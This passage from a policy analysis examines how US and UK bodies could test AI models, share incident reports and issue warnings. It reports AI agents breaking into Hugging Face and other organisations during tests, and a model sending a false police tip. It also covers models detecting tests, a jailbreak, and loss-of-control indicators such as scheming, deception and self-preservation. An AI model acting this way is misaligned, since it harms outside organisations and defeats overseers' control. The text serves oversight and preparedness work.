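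In the three-agency example, CAISI could collect the estimates, but it could not make agency A pay for the shared fix. The working group would be a natural place to settle who pays, since both of its leaders can bring a dispute to the president, though it would probably need to involve the budget office as well. The group's remit is national security, so it might never consider a weakness that mostly costs people their savings.

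*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a Federation of American Scientists fellow, proposes a larger version. The expanded body, CAISI+, would have separate directorates for model testing, emergency response and research. A statute would make its director the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could put assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees.

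Much of the design concerns secure computing. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Federation therefore wants a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by a hostile government. Without one, the centre's tests would be much more limited. The facility could be small, because other researchers estimate that testing frontier models would take only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta trained one of its large models on 16,000. Energy Department laboratories could run the less sensitive tests.

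CNAS and the Federation both start from what AI models can do, so their approaches are closer to threat analysis than to vulnerability analysis. A new director of CAISI+ could still order the help-desk experiment, but would have to argue for diverting technical staff to make the telephone calls, because the Federation proposes 80 to 150 such staff and describes their work as testing, security and research on AI itself.

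### What the proposals would cost

CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026). Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. All of the proposals would give CAISI more.

| Budget or proposal | Each year | Set-up |
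|---|---|---|
| CAISI's regular allocation | $10 million | |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House | $20 million | |
| Rosen and Covino | At least $84 million | |
| Great American AI Act, a draft bill | $100 million | |
| Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ | $67–155 million | $155–275 million |

The set-up cost exaggerates the difference in cost between the Federation's plan and the others. The Federation wants Congress to authorise the centre for an initial five years, over which CAISI+ would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion. Over the same period, Rosen and Covino's minimum would total $420 million and CAISI's present allocation $50 million. But the cheapest version of CAISI+ would cost less to run each year than Rosen and Covino's plan.

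Politicians of both parties accept that CAISI needs more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has said it needs close to $100 million a year, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But the House committee that controls spending has capped its funding at $20 million, and Transformer reports that a procedural rule stopped members from offering amendments to exceed the cap.

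All of these sums would be small compared with the losses at issue. The estimated damage from the NotPetya malware, for example, would have paid for Rosen and Covino's plan for over a century. But nobody knows how much of that damage a testing institute could have prevented, so the comparison is weak evidence of value for money. The malware spread through ordinary software, and many organisations had not installed a fix that was already available.

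### CAISI's condition in late 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*, these and the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered the top American AI companies. The earlier agreements dated from 2024, and according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the parties had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. But White House officials soon had CAISI remove the announcement from its website.

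In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the president's new executive order. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered. CAISI continued to test models internally. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing. As of September, the administration had also not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

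CAISI also lacks a permanent head. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after three months, The Next Web reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then.

The chain of command has changed too. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the report, including a White House official's explanation that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. A month later, two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the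 administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, and that this overshadowed AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others think officials who work near the president may win CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

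The dispute over Anthropic's models in June partly supports the optimists. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the government forced their withdrawal, and Fall briefed officials on what it could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests apparently mattered little. CAISI was then formally part of the Commerce Department, and its distance from the White House had not made its findings any more influential.

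But the closer supervision began before October. According to The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, so Cairncross already had a say in running it when he told it to stop publishing. A private conversation with the president may be more useful than a published report when the decision concerns one model. But fixing a weak procedure at thousands of help desks depends on people outside Washington, who have lost a source of information with no visible gain.

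An informal arrangement also depends on who holds which job. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Cairncross lost his post in November and that Jay Clayton is acting National Cyber Director while the Senate considers a successor. If the arrangement has survived, some of the government's civilian testers now answer to the head of ODNI. A developer that prefers CAISI because it is separate from the intelligence agencies would then have reason to ask how separate it still is. The Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* names Stephen Miller as the new White House chief of staff, so he, rather than Susie Wiles, would now decide the Super Intelligence Force's future.

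### How Britain divides the work

Many American supporters of CAISI have the UK's AI Security Institute in mind as a model. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes it as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, and Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Both imply roughly $80–90 million a year. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff.

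The AI Security Institute's research covers cyber attacks, other crime, AI systems that act on their own, influence on people's opinions, and societal resilience, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. The work on societal resilience is the closest to vulnerability analysis. The institute set up a team for it because of problems such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, AI agents that could destabilise financial services, and infrastructure operators who might rely on a model's wrong answers. The team's subject would include Thapa and colleagues' control-room scenario, in which a tired operator trusts a bad recommendation.

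The institute also pays outsiders to study such weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and systems such as health care, transport and financial markets. The grants total at most £4 million, which is enough to investigate promising questions but not to survey a country's hospitals.

Two other parts of the British government remain responsible for much of the related work. The National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on protecting their networks and helps them respond to serious attacks. In *Securing the age of AI*, Powell interviewed the centre's technical director for research on AI security and says AI often speeds up familiar attacks and amplifies old weaknesses. If that is right, much of the remedy will be ordinary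 security advice, which the centre already gives.

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates the National Security Risk Assessment. Departments estimate the likelihood and harm of a bad but plausible version of each emergency, and the Cabinet Office puts the results on common scales. The full assessment is secret, but the government publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register.

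Britain therefore has a regular comparison of risks by both likelihood and harm, which the American sector agencies failed to produce in 2024. But the assessment's entries are mostly events, such as a pandemic or the failure of the electricity network. Weak identity checks could make several of these events more likely without having their own entry. Someone would have to compare the entries to find which repairs would reduce more than one risk.

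Nobody in the British system appears to have that specific job. The Cabinet Office is best placed to do it because it already gathers every department's estimates. It would still depend on the AI Security Institute to know what models can do and on the National Cyber Security Centre for evidence of attacks. Some of this work happens through individuals. Transformer notes that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Such people can settle in a conversation what a committee might take months to agree, but only while they stay in those jobs.

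The British institute seems to have more influence than CAISI, although neither has regulatory powers. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their recent models both list weaknesses the institute found, and Transformer found none credited to CAISI. That comparison may be unfair, because CAISI might have reported its findings privately. These weaknesses were also all in AI models, so a good record of finding them is only indirect evidence that the institute would be good at finding weaknesses in hospitals.

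### Knowledge of hospitals and power grids

A team of AI specialists designing the help-desk experiment could easily make a mistake that a hospital manager would notice at once. They might test the written procedure, while night staff follow a quicker one because doctors cannot wait 20 minutes for a password during an emergency. Ringing back on a known number would then look like an easy fix, but in practice it would delay treatment.

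The same difficulty arises with power grids. A tester can establish that an AI assistant repeats a false instruction from a tampered manual. But whether the resulting switching action would black out a city or only trip one line depends on the load at the time, the state of neighbouring lines and how the protective equipment responds, and CAISI's staff have no special knowledge of these.

Testing AI is also harder than the 200 telephone calls suggest. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, for example whether an AI agent booked the right flight, and so miss serious mistakes along the way. Rosen and Covino warn that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. If a model behaved better during a test, the institute's percentages would understate the weakness, and everyone who used them would repeat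 the error.

One reply is that sector agencies, hospitals and utilities could second specialists to the institute for a year or two, and the institute could send testers to them. Seconding two people from each of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors would cost $8 million a year, assuming $250,000 per person. That is most of CAISI's allocation but less than a tenth of what Rosen and Covino propose. The specialists would know which questions make sense and whom to call for answers, even though two people could not know every hospital in the country.

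The current plans do not go that far. Rosen and Covino recommend staff exchanges between CAISI and its British counterpart, which would improve the testing but bring in more people with the same skills. Seconding people from the sectors would leave their employers with fewer staff. A thinly staffed water agency that lent its best engineer, for example, would have one fewer person to inspect waterworks, and the institute would probably have to pay for a replacement.

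Formal links could do more, especially if they oblige someone to respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes dividing the work this way for dangerous capabilities. Companies and testers report what they find to a coordinator, who sorts the reports and passes them to the agencies and companies able to act. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team does research alongside the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, according to SecurityInformed's report on the government's announcement. The officials who will use that research can help choose the questions.

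The institute would have to report a shared weakness to several agencies at once. It could send the help-desk results to the regulators of hospitals, banks and utilities, and each would have, say, 60 days to estimate the losses in its field and explain what it will do. A coordinator could then add up the estimates. Without a deadline and a duty to answer, each regulator could set the results aside and wait for another to act first.

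### Access that a company can withdraw

CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Transformer points out that frontier companies also have no legal obligation to heed CAISI's findings. A company that expects an embarrassing result could send the model late, restrict what the testers may do with it, or let the agreement lapse.

CNAS expects companies to be more tempted to withhold information as competition makes openness a greater disadvantage. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* gives Google as an example. In 2024 the company agreed to report publicly on what its models could do and on how outsiders had helped to assess the risks. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a short description and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Google did eventually publish both, but a month is a long wait for organisations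 exposed to a new model.

Rosen and Covino see a gap in CAISI's agreements even where companies keep their promises, because the agreements appear to cover only models that developers intend to release. Some of the most capable models may remain inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in OpenAI's internal tests. They want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models too, and to test for loss of control as well as misuse.

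An institute that lost access to unreleased models could continue the help-desk experiment with any model that the public can buy or download, because the aim is to learn about the help desk. But it could no longer find out early that a coming model will succeed twice as often, which is what hospitals would most like to know while they still have time to change their procedures.

Congress could make access compulsory. Some supporters of a civilian institute would dislike this, because developers might treat testers with legal powers as regulators and tell them as little as possible. But Congress could let the institute compel evidence without letting it punish developers. The Federation mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as a model for reporting incidents and compelling evidence. The board investigates transport accidents and can demand records from an airline, but it cannot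 fine the airline or write its rules. If an institute had similar powers, most of its conversations with developers could still be voluntary.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill closest to passing, is less ambitious. It would write CAISI's existing role into law, raise its budget to the $20 million ceiling and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer expects the stability to help with recruitment. A statute would also make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI, but a president could still leave it without a director or ignore its results. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further by taking CAISI out of NIST and having it license the organisations that audit frontier developers. That might secure CAISI's influence but make it more like a regulator.

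Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress, controlled by Trahan's party, meets in January 2027. Whoever redrafts them could add two duties that matter more than the size of the budget for dealing with shared weaknesses. One would require CAISI to publish its findings unless a named official gives Congress a written reason for withholding them. The other would require sector agencies to respond when CAISI sends them a result, because even a well-tested help-desk procedure protects nobody until regulators ask hospitals and banks to adopt it.

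## Whether the incidents of 2026 reveal a gap

Supporters of all four arrangements assume that somebody should do more analysis. A sceptic can answer that the main problem in 2026 was that officials heard about incidents too late. If companies had told the right people sooner, existing agencies might have managed the rest. Congress could instead set a reporting deadline, which would cost the government far less than creating or enlarging a body. Five cases offer some evidence on who is right, based on who knew first, how long others waited to hear, and whether anyone then looked for the same weakness elsewhere.

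### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release. Researchers at Amazon then reported a possible jailbreak. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials who had heard another company's claim of a jailbreak tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its latest models.

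On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (Irish Times, 2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had received no detailed concerns beforehand. The company told LBC that it had only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went.

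A reporting deadline would have changed little, because the news reached officials within three days of the release. They lacked an agreed judgement of how serious it was. In PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a reporter said that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted, since other models could do as much or more. A trusted analyst could have tested that claim on rival models in a few days. But CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the decision, so better analysis would have helped only if officials had been obliged to hear it before acting. Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed the haste partly on personal friction.

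One official told Axios that the withdrawal was also needed because the government's own national security systems had to be better protected first, which might take a few weeks. An analyst could have turned this claim about vulnerability into a list of weak systems with a date for each repair. The analyst would also have had to count the repairs that defenders could not make during the withdrawal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security and technology companies, some of which were hoping to use such models to find and fix software flaws.

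### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have given OpenAI until 21 July, five days after that announcement.

A body that took reports from victims might have done a little better. On 16 July it could have asked all frontier developers to check whether their agents had been active on Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have found the answer sooner. The attack was over by then, so the main benefit would have been a faster investigation.

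OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It examined more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The sceptic's best evidence is that after OpenAI described its failure, Anthropic recognised a weakness that it might share and began searching within three days of OpenAI's discovery. But Anthropic had gone about three months without noticing the April incidents, so it could not have reported them during that time. If somebody had been comparing developers' test environments in the spring, OpenAI might have heard about the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face.

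The investigations that followed depended largely on the companies' cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI each published findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. Members of Congress had asked Anthropic on 10 August whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic's first reply did not address the question, so they repeated it in a follow-up letter, which the Office of Representative Casar published. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. An investigator with the power to demand records could have answered these questions without a second letter.

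### Two governments that heard late

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, the agency that pays health and welfare benefits. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports the delay and adds that Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

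A deadline would have saved some of the 84 days, but how many depends on when OpenAI noticed. A 24-hour rule would have brought the news at least 76 days earlier if OpenAI noticed within a week, but a few days earlier at most if it noticed in the last week. The rule would also have to specify the right recipient. An American law would probably require the company to report to an American agency, which would then need an arrangement for telling the Australian government. Requiring the company to tell the affected organisation directly would be simpler.

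Late discovery and late reporting are easier to tell apart in the visa case. An Anthropic test model that was supposed to work on a practice form filed 20 applications through the State Department's real website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. The next day the White House task force announced that immediate disclosure was "not optional", though its statement named no penalty.

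Anthropic disclosed another case in the same week. On 18 July, one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went undetected for 72 days, which puts the discovery at 28 September, and the police heard about the incident in the week of 5 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Most of the delay was in detection, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the wait of about eighty days by no more than ten.

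The police website and the visa form share a weakness in that both accepted entries from a program posing as a member of the public. A prankster could exploit this to bury real murder tips under false ones, and a foreign government could exploit it to overwhelm a visa office. Courts and benefits offices use similar forms. The task force told companies to work with the affected organisations to prevent a repeat, which may protect Philadelphia but not cities that haven't yet been affected.

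Few outsiders can do the comparison themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the search for a shared weakness to Anthropic or the White House officials it briefed, unless they pass the details to someone else.

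### The espionage campaign of 2025

People directed the model in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company says it noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it, while closing accounts and alerting affected organisations and the authorities. Only a few of the roughly thirty attempted break-ins succeeded.

Reporting seems to have worked fairly well here without a federal deadline. It would be more useful to know what the breached organisations had in common and what protected the others. An analyst with access to all thirty could have compared their defences and told other organisations which had worked.

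Existing agencies do some of this work for cyber attacks. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that in August the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts to probe a line of Siemens industrial controllers. The NSA then issued advice on the weaknesses that AI helps attackers exploit, such as unpatched software, badly configured networks and weak authentication. A new body would add little to this advice. But patching would not have stopped the visa applications, because the model used a public form.

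### A deadline or an analyst

For each case, the table addresses whether a reporting deadline would have been enough and whether a designated analytic body would have changed the outcome.

| Case | Who knew first | Main delay | Would a deadline have been enough? | Would an analytic body have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Amazon researchers | None that mattered | No: officials had the news within days | Perhaps, if officials had to hear its assessment before acting |
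| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | A week from the end of the attack until OpenAI traced it | No: the victim had already gone public | Perhaps, by finding the same weakness in earlier tests |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | 84 days until the government heard | Possibly: it depends on when OpenAI noticed | Not for this portal, but it could have checked similar ones |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | The time until Anthropic noticed | No: it would have saved a week or two | Not for these applications, but it could have checked other public forms |
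| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | About two months until the public heard | Hardly relevant: Anthropic alerted victims and authorities without one | Not for the first victims, but it could have compared the targets' defences |

A deadline might have been enough in one of the five cases. A hypothetical analytic body would not have done much better, since in three cases it could have helped only the organisations that might be hit next. That benefit is real but hard to demonstrate. For example, if an analyst had persuaded other cities to protect their tip lines, nobody could have counted the false tips this prevented.

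In most of the cases involving AI agents, noticing the problem took longer than reporting it. A reporting deadline or a central analyst would shorten the time to notice only if developers keep good records and someone reads them. A deadline that runs from discovery may even make matters worse, because a company can avoid having anything to report by not searching its records. Anthropic's search of 141,000 runs led to three embarrassing headlines. Any reporting law would therefore also need to require developers to review their test records regularly or let an outsider do so.

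### What better reporting rules would do

The most complete proposal for such a law comes from Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega, of the research organisation Apollo Research, takes his model from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. His regime has three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. One claim in it might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to carry out a realistic cyber attack.
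2. Any event that weakens one of these claims counts as an incident, whether or not anybody has suffered harm. The developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency can coordinate an emergency response.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the relevant documents. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their safety and security procedures.

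The written claims would have been useful in June. Anthropic and the Commerce Department could at least have argued about whether Amazon's finding contradicted a specific statement about Fable's safeguards. Near misses would also count, so the agency would not have to wait until someone was harmed.

Ortega's plan gives limited support to the idea that reporting rules are enough, because much of the plan is analysis. The agency he proposes would work out why an incident happened and make other companies apply the lesson. A legislature that adopted only the 24-hour rule would leave out the staff who read the reports. The plan is also one-sided, because the agency could order every developer to change its procedures but could not order a city to protect its tip line.

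The regime would cover only AI systems that the public can use. The Hugging Face, Medicare and visa incidents all arose in training or testing, so they would fall outside it. Ortega notes, though, that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

Federal guidance published on 16 October 2026 covers much of what he leaves out. CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance centres on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. It also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

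The agencies ask companies to monitor agents, preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should also share details of incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. Better monitoring, unlike a deadline, would address the 72 days in Philadelphia. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the practices.

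The agencies deliberately leave out actions that an adversary directs. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they treat such actions as instructed. The guidance therefore doesn't cover the espionage campaign or the Fable jailbreak, but Ortega's law could cover both. Neither scheme covers all five cases alone, but together they would. The same weakness could appear in reports under both schemes, so someone would still have to read the two sets together.

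The October guidance gives the victims no role. As the Mitiga executive points out in TechRadar, none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices were not written for them. Leaving them out limits what the reports can contain. OpenAI can describe what its agent did in the Medicare portal, but Services Australia knows what the portal was supposed to prevent and which other government sites have the same design.

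Hoefer makes the broadest argument for reporting. One strange event is easy to dismiss, but a collection of reports can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Evaluators would learn what to test for, insurers would learn which precautions reduce losses, and courts could tell a foreseeable failure from a new one. He also acknowledges that a frank report creates legal risk for the company.

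A shared record does not exist yet, but it would make analysis easier and more reliable under any of the four arrangements. At a workshop in May, NIST heard from more than 400 participants about gaps in monitoring and reporting, and some wanted common formats for describing incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants also pointed out that an AI system may behave differently when investigators repeat the conditions of an incident, so evidence that nobody saved at the time may be lost. NIST is still planning to study what AI incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

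### Dangers that allow less time

Five cases are a small and unusual sample. The public knows about them because a company chose to disclose them or somebody else noticed. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October, and its author's own tally of incidents is more than 80. CNA reports that companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had found them. A company that searches hard for incidents and publishes them freely will look worse than one that does neither.

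The cases are also alike. All five happened on computer networks, none involved biology, and none spread from one sector to another. Three arose in training or testing, where developers may leave out safeguards that the public versions of their models have. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, for example, its models ran without the usual monitoring for misuse. The sample provides evidence of how institutions handled small cyber incidents, but little evidence of how they would handle a pathogen.

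In *The Next Mythos Moments*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that Mythos was in some ways easy to deal with and that the next cases will be harder (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of the model to find and patch flaws in their software, and a few weeks' head start may have been all that defenders needed. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and sturdier infrastructure take much longer to prepare. Some decisions are also hard to reverse. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and a government cannot easily recover advanced chips that it has allowed companies to export.

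This weakens the case for relying on deadlines. Suppose a company takes 10 days to report a danger, and the remedy is a software patch that takes 20 days. A one-day reporting deadline cuts the total from 30 days to 21, or by 30%. If the remedy is a stockpile that takes two years to build, the same deadline cuts the total from 740 days to 731, or by about 1%. To save more time than that, somebody has to start work on the stockpile before the first report arrives.

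Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that officials with no tests or standards ready may see only a choice between banning a model and tolerating it, and may act on whatever happens to come to their attention. If nothing compels disclosure, executives who remember how the government treated Mythos might hesitate to tell it that their next model has dangerous biological capabilities. This is an argument for mandatory reporting, so the article supports both remedies to some extent. The two fellows want CAISI to prepare tests for open models now, and suggest that governments may need to screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment.

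Their argument depends on a forecast. The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks regard most of these dangers as hypothetical, though Sacks has conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos are more real. Money spent on a danger that never arrives is wasted, but less is wasted if the measure also protects against something else. Pathogen surveillance and protective equipment would help in a natural epidemic, whatever AI can do. Tighter limits on chip exports would be harder to justify if the predicted shortage does not occur, because they would mostly have annoyed allies and hurt American sellers.

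None of this preparation strictly requires a new body. A health department could build the stockpile, and CAISI could test open models if it had the staff. The difficulty comes when both compete for the same money as a water agency that wants new pump controllers. Incident reports will not help a budget official choose between preparing for a pandemic that has not started and preparing for an attack that nobody has attempted.

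## Whether the body that analyses should also warn

That official needs someone to tell her when one of these dangers has become likely enough to justify the spending. Some former officials want a separate office whose only job is to warn, because the analysts who study the danger can have reasons to keep quiet, even though they seem the obvious people to give the warning.

### From a scenario to a response

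Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to detect a coming attack. Analysts decide beforehand what they would expect to see if the danger were growing, and then look for it. During the Cold War, for example, Western analysts watched for Soviet army units leaving their barracks. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to AI systems that stray so far from their limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results.

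The analysts start by choosing scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which an AI company hands much of its research to a new model. The new model makes research about ten times faster, compared with two or three times for the previous model. Tests suggest that it can recognise when it is being tested and may soon be able to break out of the company's secure computers. Managers fear that a less cautious competitor will overtake them if they stop. Wasil and colleagues claim only that the scenario is plausible, which is enough for planning.

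A small staff cannot watch for everything, so it helps to grade the scenarios. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by how long the harm would last and how severe it would be, using economic damage as a proxy for severity. Both scales are arbitrary. They can separate a passing malfunction from a permanent disaster, but are little help in judging which of two similar scenarios is worse.

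Next, the analysts work out which parts of each scenario someone could observe early. The jump in research speed is a good indicator because the company can measure it before anything has gone wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven behaviours as indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing goals that worked in training but cause harm elsewhere, and gradual drift. By February 2026 they had found documented cases, which they call "indications", of all seven. The appearance of these behaviours can therefore no longer serve as the alarm, and analysts have to watch whether they are becoming more common or more harmful.

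That requires thresholds, especially for a danger that builds slowly and offers no obvious moment to speak up. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* with the three researchers, the interviewer expects loss of control to arrive "Gradually, and then suddenly", as bankruptcy does in a Hemingway novel. Their framework has a scale of warning levels:

| Level | What observers have seen |
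|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections that fail, harm on a large scale |

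The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into another company's systems, and measurable harm appears only at Level 4. The scale barely accounts for tests that affect outside systems. Its background assumptions also soon became outdated. When the Institute for Security and Technology introduced the framework, it said that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. By November the European Commission was calling events at OpenAI and Anthropic "loss-of-control incidents".

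Somebody then has to collect the observations, most of which would come from inside AI companies. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with employees, resident auditors modelled on the inspectors at nuclear plants, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In their scenario, some employees are worried but don't know whom to tell. Good indicators don't help if nobody checks them, as when Anthropic overlooked the April break-ins until July.

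Finally, the reports go to someone who can judge what they mean, and a response follows. Rosen and Covino want ODNI to develop indicators with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, and to agree with the National Security Council on responses for when AI capabilities cross each threshold, such as stronger export controls and more investment in automated defences. They would also create a council to convene outside experts once an incident passes a set level of severity. Agreeing on responses early lets officials debate them before they know whose model or budget is involved. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also favours preparing emergency protocols. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues left specific remedies to later publications, so a government that adopted their scale would still have to decide what anyone must do at Level 3.

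These indicators mostly concern AI systems and foreign rivals, but the method could also cover a shared weakness. In the help-desk experiment, the indicator would be the share of test calls in which a model obtains a new password, and the threshold might be 20%. When a new model exceeded that threshold, the regulators of hospitals, banks and utilities would have a week to tell organisations to start ringing employees back. Whoever sent the warning would need to understand how the testers made the calls, because a hospital manager would want to know whether the result applied to her own staff.

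### When a warning is worth giving

The right threshold depends on what a response costs as well as on what it saves. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss that acting in time would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting. A warning is worth giving when

*p* × *L* > *C*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. Only avoidable loss counts, so the rule gives no reason to spend money on a disaster that nobody can prevent or reduce.

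If an attack would cause $10 billion of avoidable loss and precautions would cost $100 million, officials should receive a warning whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1%. But the head of the warning body may suffer for a false alarm, through complaints from companies, hostile hearings or a smaller budget. If she weighs that political damage as equal to a $400 million loss, her threshold rises to 5% (or 4.8% if she counts the damage only when no attack comes). At a 2% chance she stays silent, although precautions costing $100 million would prevent an average of $200 million in losses. She may do this without being dishonest, for example by asking for another month of evidence.

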